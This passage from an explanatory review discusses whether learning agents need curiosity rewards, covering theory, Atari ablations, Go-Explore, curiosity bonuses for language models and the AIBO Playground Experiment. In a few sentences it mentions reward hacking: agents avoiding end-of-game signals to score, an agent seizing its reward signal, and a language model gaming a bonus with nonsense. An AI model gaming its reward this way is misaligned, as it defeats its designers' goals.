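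A novelty reward makes the lock easy to open if the learner can see how far it has got. Reaching each choice for the first time earns a reward, so the learner is rewarded for progress long before the lock opens. A learner that remembers what worked makes at most one mistake at each choice and opens the lock within 21 attempts. If the lock gives no sign of progress, every stage looks the same and the novelty reward doesn't help.

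Random exploration can be hopeless, but there are other alternatives to curiosity. A learner rewarded only for opening the lock could open it as quickly as a curious one if it knew how such locks work. After a mistake, it would repeat the presses that had worked and then try the other button. Another method is optimism, where the learner starts by overestimating the value of every action. Trying an action lowers its estimate, so the untried actions look better.

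The rewards for a task can also run out. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't earn any more by learning, and a reward for learning itself would soon run out there too. The drive matters more when the task is easy but the world around it is rich. A robot that already earns the maximum reward for keeping one shelf tidy has no reason to find out what is in the next room unless something rewards it for doing so.

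### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

A less obvious argument is that a learner can sometimes earn more of the designer's reward by pursuing a different one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the search through possible reward functions that Barto describes. The designer has a measure of success $F$, such as the number of meals that a simulated animal eats in its life. For a given agent $A$ and a range of environments $E$, the best reward function is

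$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where $h$ is the agent's whole life in environment $E$ when it learns from the reward $r$. In other words, the designer lets the agent live many lives with each candidate reward and keeps the candidate that leads to the most meals. A plain reward for eating is one of the candidates, so the winner can never do worse than that. This is true by definition. What Singh and colleagues had to find out by experiment was whether any other reward does better, and whether it looks like curiosity.

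In one simulation, a bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. It plans far ahead, but its model predicts what will happen from the current observation alone, so it can't use the fact that it just found a corridor empty. With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

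The best reward the search found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done lately. It measured the latter by $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. With this reward the bird ate 408.7 worms. The plain reward failed because the bird's model predicted food where it had eaten before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward kept it checking the corridors, which it had to do all its life because it never knew where the next worm would be.

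The bird might have done just as well with a better memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same simulation for longer and added a bird that remembers which corridors it has checked since it last ate.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Plain reward for eating | 0.0086 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Extra reward for neglected actions | 74.5 |
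| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

The extra reward recovered about two-thirds of what the bird with the better memory could get. In a further experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, which moved at random whatever its reward. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to find a path to any worm. It helped most in between, in some cases as much as planning at least two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward different from the designer's.

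If they are right, a built-in drive makes up for a learner's limitations, and a designer could often replace it with more memory or computing power. But better hardware may never make such drives useless, since the world contains far more to learn than any machine could hold.

A short life is a limitation too. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, an animal lived for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried penalised the animal by 0.05 on most steps when it was hungry, but by only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. The animal therefore spent the foodless half of its life opening boxes, so it knew where they were when the food arrived and could start eating straight away. It ate more over its life than an animal with the best reward based on eating alone, even though that reward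 made use of the optimism trick. Under some other rewards, animals opened boxes even more but ate less because they didn't stop to take the food.

A temporary reward might not have worked here. Engineers often use shaping rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these rewards disappears as learning continues, so the animal could have stopped opening boxes before there was any food in them. But the lasting reward for opening boxes was useful, and therefore favored by the search, only because food did eventually appear.

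These searches covered simple rewards that the researchers had chosen in advance. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead trained a neural network to produce the reward. In one of their tests, each agent had a life of 200 episodes to look for an invisible goal, which stayed in one place for that agent but moved for the next. Each new agent started with a random policy and inherited only the reward function. This function was trained solely to increase the task reward over whole lives, yet it came to encourage agents to explore places they were uncertain about, much like a hand-written curiosity reward.

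### Information as a means to reward

The main argument against built-in drives is that a good enough reward maximiser will explore anyway whenever exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5. A new option either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the learner thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it gives 1. If the learner has only one choice to make, it should take the familiar option, because the new one has an expected reward of only 0.4.

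Over $N$ choices, it can try the new option once and then stick with whichever is better. With probability 0.4 it gets 1 every time. Otherwise it gets nothing the first time and 0.5 for each of the remaining $N-1$ choices. The expected total is

$$0.4N + 0.6\times 0.5\,(N-1) = 0.7N - 0.3.$$

Always choosing the familiar option would yield $0.5N$, so trying the new one first is better from $N=2$. Trying the new option first yields 1.1 rather than 1 over two choices, and 6.7 rather than 5 over ten. The first try yields 0.1 less on average than the familiar option, but the information it provides adds an average of 0.2 to each later choice, or $0.2(N-1)$ in total.

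A learner needs no curiosity reward to explore. It only has to keep track of its beliefs and plan for how they will change. Theorists call such a learner Bayes-optimal. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found that a network trained only for reward can also learn to explore if tasks recur and it remembers earlier attempts.

A Bayes-optimal learner can still explore too little if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose the familiar option yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and the learner believes the new option has only a 1 per cent chance of yielding 1 per step and otherwise yields nothing. If the learner discounts later rewards by $\gamma=0.95$ per step, the familiar option is worth 10 in total and trying the new one first is worth about 9.6, so the learner never tries it. If the new option does yield 1, the learner will get only half the reward it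 could have had.

Something similar can happen even to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser. AIXI considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power to do this. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that AIXI still doesn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in some worlds its average shortfall from the best possible policy never shrinks to zero.

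Aslanides and colleagues describe two agents that do meet this standard. BayesExp acts like AIXI, but explores for a fixed period whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount of information by doing so. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it for a while before drawing another. Only BayesExp has an explicit drive to gain information. The theory therefore shows that a learner may have to explore more than its expected reward would justify, but not that curiosity has to be the reason.

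An information drive can also satisfy a stricter standard, which requires the agent's shortfall itself to go to zero, not only its average. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets this standard by exploring with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. A designer may not always want this, because the standard concerns only the long run and doesn't count the reward the agent loses along the way. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, exploring more than they justify reduces its reward on average, and in a dangerous world the agent may be destroyed before it can use what it learns.

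### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a bold case for ordinary reward in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and eventually run a company.

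Although the paper isn't specifically about open-ended learning, its reasoning applies. The agent can always collect more pebbles, so its reward need not run out. Silver and colleagues also argue that a rich world forces an agent to keep learning, because it can't hold all the knowledge it might need in advance. An early human, for example, might have been born in the Arctic and faced polar bears, or in Africa and faced lions. If this is right, a rich enough world and a simple goal could take the place of curiosity.

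An agent that maximised the number of pebbles it collected would probably need all those abilities, but an agent learning by trial and error might never acquire them. It might get a steady reward from the nearest beach and never try quarrying, especially as the first steps towards a quarry would bring in no pebbles. Silver and colleagues only conjecture that learning would produce these abilities. They give no guarantee of how much experience it would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. The 20-choice lock is close to being such an environment for a learner that explores at random.

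They do have a partial answer to the problem of rare rewards. A learner can treat its own estimates of future reward as intermediate signals, use predictions of what it will observe to plan, and watch what other agents do. The reward estimates don't help with the lock, because they stay at zero until it has opened once. Planning might help if the learner can see its progress, as might watching another agent open the lock.

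The hypothesis is also more compatible with built-in drives than its title suggests. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal, citing the 2010 paper on searching for reward functions. They also suggest that animals may learn by maximising an intrinsic reward that evolution gave them because it served reproduction. On their view, a learner might need curiosity as a means to reward, but not as an ultimate goal.

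TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the hypothesis on other grounds, calling it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complaining that Silver and colleagues repeat their claim without specific evidence. The charge of vagueness has some merit, because one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some reward, including a reward for surprise. Silver and colleagues try to exclude such cases by claiming that abilities arise as by-products of simple, practical goals. Their best example does provide specific evidence, but only about a game with fixed rules. The program AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

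Two other replies, *Scalar reward is not enough* and *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), object to summarising every objective in one number. They favour separate rewards, partly for safety. This would let a designer limit curiosity without blending it into the task reward. Separating the rewards doesn't settle whether curiosity is needed, because a learner with several task rewards would explore for the same instrumental reasons as a learner with one.

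### Agents rewarded only for knowledge

Other theorists have gone to the opposite extreme and studied agents with no task at all. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, argues that AIXI isn't fully autonomous because it needs a "teacher" to provide its rewards. His alternative is rewarded only for what it learns. In the later version of this agent, the reward at step $t$ is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs,

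$$u_t = H(w_{t-1}) - H(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to all the possible worlds after its observation at that step. Aslanides and colleagues note that knowledge-seeking agents can otherwise be built in the same way as reward-maximising ones.

Such an agent earns reward by exploring, so exploration and reward don't conflict. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau adds that knowledge is harder to fake than reward. An agent that gains control of its reward signal can set it to the maximum, but it learns nothing by reading a message it wrote itself. His 2011 agent still had the noisy-TV problem, because it treated noise as information.

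Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They proved that their agent gives noise no value, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns its true environment well enough to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. A reward maximiser may learn much less, because it can ignore any part of the world that it expects to be unrewarding. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes knowledge seekers as learning the environment more effectively than reward maximisers.

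Even so, a knowledge seeker may not go on learning forever. Its rewards add up like those for learning progress on a fixed exam, so the total can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely worlds can earn at most 10 bits in total. If it starts with infinitely many possible worlds, the initial entropy can be infinite, and then this calculation sets no limit.

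A drive simply to gain information also values all information equally, so one bit about the arrangement of pebbles on a beach counts as much as one bit about the cause of a disease. This matters little in a theory that allows unlimited memory and computing power, but a real learner has to choose what to learn. With only this drive, it could fill its memory with facts about pebbles. It needs some other way to judge what is worth knowing, and task rewards can provide one.

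### Planning costs and endless tasks

In practice, a learner that explores only to gain later reward has to estimate what information is worth. This is easy with two options but very hard in more complex environments. Aslanides and colleagues tested their agents on grids where an agent has five actions and senses whether there is a wall on each of its four sides, which gives 16 possible readings and 80 combinations of action and reading at each step. An agent that planned ten steps ahead by brute force might have to consider $80^{10}$ (about $10^{19}$) sequences, not counting the different rewards it might receive.

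*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) calls exact planning of this kind intractable in general and proposes a bonus as a substitute that takes less computation. The bonus is proportional to the square root of the variance in the agent's beliefs about its environment, so the agent tends to investigate whatever it is least sure of. In one test, a cave game called Hunt the Wumpus in which too much exploring can be fatal, the method compared well with others because it drew on prior knowledge of the game. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the variance bonus mathematically guarantees a limit on the number of steps a learner needs to come close to the best policy for the true environment. Another bonus works faster, but guarantees only that the learner will come close to the best policy given its initial beliefs.

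Such a bonus is a built-in drive even though its purpose is purely instrumental. A learner that can't feasibly calculate the value of information may therefore need a drive, or some other rule of thumb such as Thompson sampling, even if an ideal reward maximiser wouldn't.

Extra computing power won't make a reward maximiser seek information that will never affect any reward, because that information is worthless to it. In the two-option example, a learner that hasn't tried the new option by its last choice has no reason to try it then. In the world with the boxes, an ideal reward maximiser would have practised during the foodless years only if it thought food might come.

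One way round this is never to let the tasks end. In the example, the value of information would then grow without limit, at least for a learner that didn't discount the future. The endless row of switches described by Zhu and Van Roy shows that this can work. But an endless supply of tasks isn't enough. A perfect player could play noughts and crosses forever without learning anything. A new lock every day with a random combination wouldn't help either, because once the learner had worked out how such locks behave, nothing it learned from one would help with the next. The tasks have to keep changing while having enough in common for old knowledge to help with new ones. These conditions are much the same as novelty and learnability in the DeepMind definition of open-endedness.

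The learner also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose an experiment lowers reward by 1 unit now but adds 1 unit at every step, starting 1,000 steps later. If the learner discounts by $\gamma=0.99$ per step, those benefits are worth about 0.004 now, so it won't do the experiment. With $\gamma=0.999$, they are worth about 370. A curiosity reward could get the more short-sighted learner to do the experiment, because that reward arrives as soon as the learner finds something out.

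A learner that was far-sighted and explored well enough could therefore do without a drive of its own if it had an endless supply of suitable tasks. Rivals or a changing world might produce those tasks without any reward for learning, but a procedure like the one that chose AdA's tasks has a version of the drive built in.

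## Experiments that add or remove a curiosity reward in simulated agents

In theory, a learner that plans far enough ahead and explores well enough does not need a curiosity reward. Researchers test whether real learners explore well enough by training the same agent with and without the reward. This experiment, called an ablation, measures how much the reward helps one learner in one environment after a certain amount of training.

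### Playing without the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) first removed the ordinary reward, such as the game score, and trained agents only on a curiosity reward based on prediction error. They used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and several simulated mazes and robots. The agents also got no signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score highly just by learning to avoid that signal.

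The best version of the curious agent scored more points than random play in about 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a half-broken wall is harder to predict than a complete one. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, so the agent learned to stay alive and keep hitting bricks. In Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels when Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of the game at once.

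Beating random play is a weak test, and the games themselves may have helped the agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games so that seeking novelty tends to earn points. When it doesn't, curiosity does not reliably raise the score. In Pong, for example, the agent learned to prolong the rally instead of winning it.

The same study also includes a true ablation. An agent started at one end of a nine-room maze and got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the other end. It never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably if trained for long enough.

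Results were less clear when Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward to the score in five Atari games with rare rewards. Average game scores rose in four of them, but each average came from only three runs. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, so only one of the three runs scored anything.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the rest of Atari

One of those five games, Montezuma's Revenge, became the standard test for curiosity rewards. The player explores underground rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared three agents on this and five other hard games: one with no bonus, one with a bonus for prediction error, and one with a bonus from random network distillation, which works as a rough visit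 count. Most runs lasted nearly two billion frames, or about a year of continuous play.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
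| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. The prediction-error agent did badly on Montezuma's Revenge because it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. To stop agents from memorising a route, the experimenters had the game occasionally repeat the previous action. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door, and the prediction-error agent kept earning a curiosity reward from that uncertainty.

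Once the more successful agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them. The agent also rarely finished the first level, which has six doors and only four keys. To open the last two doors, a player has to leave two easier ones shut, and the novelty bonus gave the agent too little reason to save its keys.

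In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether such gains carry over to other games. They used one strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, throughout and changed only how it explored. Four versions had a curiosity or novelty bonus, while the simplest alternative, ε-greedy, took a random action a small fraction of the time. On Montezuma's Revenge, versions with three of the bonuses averaged around 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far above ε-greedy. But random network distillation did no better than an older bonus based on approximate visit counts, which suggests that some of the apparent progress in curiosity rewards had come from better learning algorithms.

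In the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses had no visible advantage over random actions. Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them. Tuning two of the bonuses on a different set of games didn't change this conclusion.

The scores Ali Taïga and colleagues recorded during training show how much an ablation's result depends on when training stops. Here are their scores on four games with ε-greedy alone and with random network distillation.

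| Game | 10 million frames, no bonus | 10 million, with bonus | 50 million, no bonus | 50 million, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 117,167 | 172,135 | 831,286 | 807,958 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.5 | 1.5 | 553 | 2,790 |
| Venture | 25 | 16 | 1,460 | 1,435 |
| Chopper Command | 2,495 | 914 | 6,438 | 2,087 |

After 10 million frames, the curiosity bonus seemed useful on Atlantis and almost useless on Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, it seemed useful on Montezuma's Revenge but almost useless on Atlantis, where it had only sped up learning. It still hurt the agent's performance on Chopper Command.

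The Venture scores are the most relevant to whether curiosity is necessary. In the random network distillation experiments, the agent without a bonus never scored a point in Venture. Rainbow, also without a bonus, scored 1,460 with about a fortieth as much training. So a bonus that one learner needs may be useless to a better learner, much as the simulated birds that could plan far enough ahead gained nothing from an extra reward. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may manage without a bonus because it replays important memories more often, so it needs to experience a rare event fewer times to learn from it.

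### An archive instead of a curiosity reward

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that curious agents fail for two reasons. They lose track of promising places, and their exploratory actions throw them off course when they try to go back. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together, and repeats a simple loop:

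1. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the game to exactly that point.
3. It takes random actions from there.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

Go-Explore then trains a neural network on the best routes, and the network practises until it can cope with randomness in the game. Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. When Ecoffet and colleagues also gave the method room numbers, coordinates and other details of the game, its average on Montezuma's Revenge rose to more than 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

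These results beat the records set with random network distillation, but curiosity rewards remained in use. Agent57, which uses a curiosity reward, reached human-level scores across the Atari games at about the same time, although Ecoffet and colleagues point out that its tests were easier and mostly free of randomness.

The most direct comparison with curiosity used a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found ways to do this for all four shelves. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward for rarely visited situations, using the same categories as Go-Explore's archive. This agent never earned the shelf reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore had used to explore. It earned novelty rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. An agent with no curiosity reward also failed.

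Go-Explore therefore shows that an agent can explore very well without a curiosity reward, and that such a reward can fail where another method succeeds. But Go-Explore still records what is new in an archive and uses that record to choose where to go next, so the built-in drive has arguably just moved from the agent's reward to the search procedure. The version with these scores also relied on restoring the game to an earlier point, which is impossible in the real world.

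### Learning to explore from ordinary reward

Rentschler and Roberts trained an agent without an exploration bonus or an archive. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The agent then chose the action with the highest estimate.

In one task, the agent repeatedly pulled one of three levers, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. After an average of $n$ pulls, a new set of levers replaced the old one. Rentschler and Roberts scaled the results so that random play scored 0 and always pulling the best lever scored 1. With $n=30$, the agent scored 0.704, Thompson sampling 0.614, and ε-greedy 0.499. Thompson sampling is designed for good long-run results, so a method trained for short blocks can outperform it.

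The agent's advantage over random play shrank as the levers changed more often, to 0.509 with $n=10$, 0.325 with $n=3$ and about zero with $n=1$. The last result was inevitable, because no agent can beat chance with a single pull of an unfamiliar lever. It shows that information was useless in that setting, but it doesn't establish that the agent had lost the ability to explore.

The agent's score also depended on the length of its memory. With $n=30$, it still scored 0.547 when it could see only the last 64 tokens, the small units into which the model divides its record, but it scored about zero with 32. In a second task, the agent had to cross a grid without falling into holes and earned more for reaching the goal quickly. Each attempt took more steps than in the first task, so the agent needed a longer memory. Its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

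With the levers, the agent explored about as well as before when Rentschler and Roberts trained it to value only the immediate payout. They had expected it to also need training that gave credit for rewards in later episodes. They suggest that the network's estimates vary so much with the details of its history that they act like the random draws in Thompson sampling. On the grid, removing long-term credit lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, so this effect wasn't enough to replace it.

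The agent's training data came from a program that chose actions uniformly at random, so the agent never had to find rewards through its own exploration. Rentschler and Roberts also filled its memory with the results of random actions before each test. The experiment therefore shows only that a network can learn from ordinary reward when to seek information, provided that something else supplies varied experience, as random actions did here without any preference for novelty. In a large maze, random actions might never reach the goal, and the training data would then contain no reward to learn from. Even on the small grid, some agents never found the goal, and others stopped exploring after finding it early by chance.

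Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, tackled a similar problem with rare rewards by adding a drive to seek information. They trained one policy to explore and another to use what it found. The exploring policy earned a reward for information about which task it was facing, plus a share of the ordinary reward. Their method beat rival methods by a large margin on simulated robot tasks, but the rivals differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the information reward.

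Their reward also dealt well with noise. It compared the errors of two predictors, one that saw the agent's history and one that was told which task the agent was doing. Noise was equally unpredictable to both, so it cancelled out. In a noisy part of one test environment, the informed predictor had an average error of 1.312, while the reward averaged −0.006. However, someone has to label the tasks during training.

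### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards those that reach the correct result. Because the model has already learned from a great deal of text, it can often get some answers right from the start, so it is rarely as lost as the agent in the nine-room maze. A more common problem is that it settles on a few ways of answering and stops trying others.

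Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to reward unusual answers by counting how often similar ones had appeared. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and sorted these lists into cells, but most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were of little use for identifying new reasoning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also describes simple counts as unsuitable for so many possible answers. It adds that prediction error and random network distillation need extra networks, which are awkward to run alongside a large language model.

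Dai and colleagues based their curiosity bonuses on the model's own uncertainty. One bonus was larger when the model had given a low probability to the words it wrote, and another was larger when several estimates of the answer's likely reward disagreed. Their method raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, by about 3 percentage points over the same kind of training without a bonus.

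A model could exploit the first bonus by writing improbable nonsense. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction of the ordinary reward and typically reduced its weight during training. With the bonus, unusual correct answers gain the most and confident mistakes lose the most. The bonus is therefore a temporary aid to learning from a set of problems with known answers, and the improvement doesn't show that the model would keep learning after those problems ran out.

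*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward to keep a model's attempts at a problem varied. The method also rewards the model for consistent reasoning, which it judges by comparing those attempts, and it would have little to compare if they all became alike.

### When a bonus decides success, saves time or does harm

A recent set of controlled experiments helps explain the mixed results. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested two novelty bonuses on networks with different kinds of memory, with ten runs per combination. In one task, the agent had to discover an invisible path that stayed the same throughout an episode, and every wrong step sent it back to the start. In another, it had to look at an object and later choose the matching branch of a corridor, where guessing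 would succeed half the time. In a third, it saw ten symbols in a fixed order and had to repeat them backwards.

The results below are for the E3B bonus, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. RetNet, GRU and LSTM are types of neural network with memory.

| Task | Network | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible path | RetNet | 16% | 56% |
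| Invisible path | GRU | 14% | 18% |
| Invisible path | No memory | 6% | 0% |
| Matching object | LSTM | 50% | 98% |
| Repeating symbols | GRU | 90% | 90% |
| Invisible path, with a reward for progress | RetNet | 75% | 61% |
| Invisible path, with a penalty for wrong steps | RetNet | 0% | 55% |

The bonus determined whether the agent succeeded when it had to find information that the ordinary reward didn't lead it to. The agent also needed a memory good enough to use what it found, which is why the bonus did little for the GRU on the invisible path. The bonus made no difference in the task with symbols, because the symbols appeared whatever the agent did.

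How often agents received the ordinary reward mattered less than which behaviour it encouraged. When Malegaonkar and colleagues rewarded each step of progress along the path, E3B distracted most networks. The other bonus, which rewards only first visits within an episode, usually did less harm. But when they rewarded returns to familiar squares equally often, every network did badly without a bonus, and adding E3B brought RetNet back to 55 per cent.

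The penalty for wrong steps was tiny, and an agent that had learned the path could avoid it entirely, so it didn't change the best strategy. Yet without a bonus, every network learned to stay on known safe squares and never completed the path. Either bonus got the better networks moving again, even though one bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty per step. A learner that is penalized for mistakes may therefore need some incentive to explore, but the incentive doesn't have to be larger than the penalty for each mistake.

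A bonus can still do harm when the ordinary reward is a good enough guide, or when the bonus stops varying much between situations. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) found an early example in the game Q\*bert. After the game changed dramatically, the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, so almost every situation earned a similar bonus, and the agent's score fell.

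All these experiments measured success on tasks chosen in advance, so they are better evidence about exploration than about open-ended learning. Ali Taïga and colleagues came closest to testing continued learning when they extended some of their Atari runs from 200 million to a billion frames. In the hard games, most scores levelled off and some fell, with or without a bonus. Only random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge clearly benefited from the extra training. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that the bonuses may have collapsed once the agents stopped making progress, and that different settings might have helped. In most of these runs, adding a curiosity reward was not enough to keep the agents learning, even though they had not mastered the games.

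## Experiments with robots that choose what to practise

An Atari agent can get a year's worth of practice because a computer can run many copies of a game at once, but a physical robot has to practise in real time. In an early version of the experiments by Forestier and colleagues, a robot arm took five seconds over each movement, so 20,000 attempts would take more than a day. Developmental roboticists, who try to build machines that learn somewhat as infants do, think the case for built-in drives is strongest for physical robots because they can't waste much practice.

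A robot could easily waste nearly all of its practice time. In the later experiments, 20 numbers described each movement of the arm. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be more than a million possible movements, and trying them all at five seconds each would take two months. In many real situations, most movements achieve nothing or have the same effect as many others.

Other movements have effects that the robot can't learn to predict. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of running fast into a wall. The direction of the bounce depends on details of the robot and the wall that the robot can't measure. A robot rewarded for prediction error might therefore keep crashing, a form of the noisy-TV problem that can be dangerous as well as time-consuming.

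An engineer could instead write a reward and a series of easier exercises for each skill. Oudeyer and colleagues object that this is impractical for a robot meant to learn thousands of skills, and that engineers often misjudge which exercises a robot will find easy. These are objections to writing exercises by hand, and a program that generated suitable ones might overcome them just as well as intrinsic motivation would.

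### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues built a system that chooses actions by learning progress. They first tried it on a simulated robot that shared a room with a toy and had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. The robot could set the speed of its two wheels and make sounds. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in a second range stopped the toy, and the distance then depended on how the robot moved. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. The robot concentrated first on sounds in the first range, then on sounds in the second, and mostly avoided the third.

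Over 100 runs, robots guided by progress learned to predict their distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as robots that chose actions at random. The random robots did better for roughly the first 3,000 actions, because a third of their sounds stopped the toy while the other robots were still practising the easy sounds. The test covered only the part of the problem that the experimenters knew was worth learning.

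Their better-known Playground Experiment used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog on a baby's play mat. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite. It had one toy it could bite and another it could bash. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. The dog learned to predict these readings for each action. Its software divided the possible actions into regions and usually picked an action from the region where its prediction errors had been falling fastest.

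Each run took up to a day. In one that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the dog went through these stages:

1. It acted at random and hardly ever bit or bashed anything.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions without aiming at the toy.
4. It bashed, again without looking at the right toy.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which went in and out of view.
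6. It concentrated on the toy it could bite and often succeeded in biting it.
7. It concentrated on the toy it could bash and often succeeded in bashing it.

Nobody had given the dog a reward for biting or bashing. To find out how typical this run was, Oudeyer and colleagues used recordings of several thousand real actions to build a simulation of the mat, and ran it 200 times. In every run, the simulated dog went through a period when it regularly bit successfully, and in 78 per cent it went through one when it regularly bashed successfully. In 34 per cent of runs, the dog at first only looked, then aimed its actions badly, and later aimed both biting and bashing well. Some dogs learned to bash before they learned to bite.

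The usual order is partly due to the robot's design. The dog needed two numbers to control looking, three for biting and four for bashing, so there was less to learn about the earlier activities. Oudeyer and colleagues also report no comparison with random actions on the mat. They argue that random actions would rarely have any effect, and results from the first stage support this, but a hand-written series of exercises might have worked as well as the drive.

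The dog also faced an unusually simple problem because it waited for the toys to come to rest after every action. Nothing it did changed what it could do next, so it never had to do something uninteresting to reach something interesting, as is often necessary when learning to use tools.

### Goals that lead to other goals

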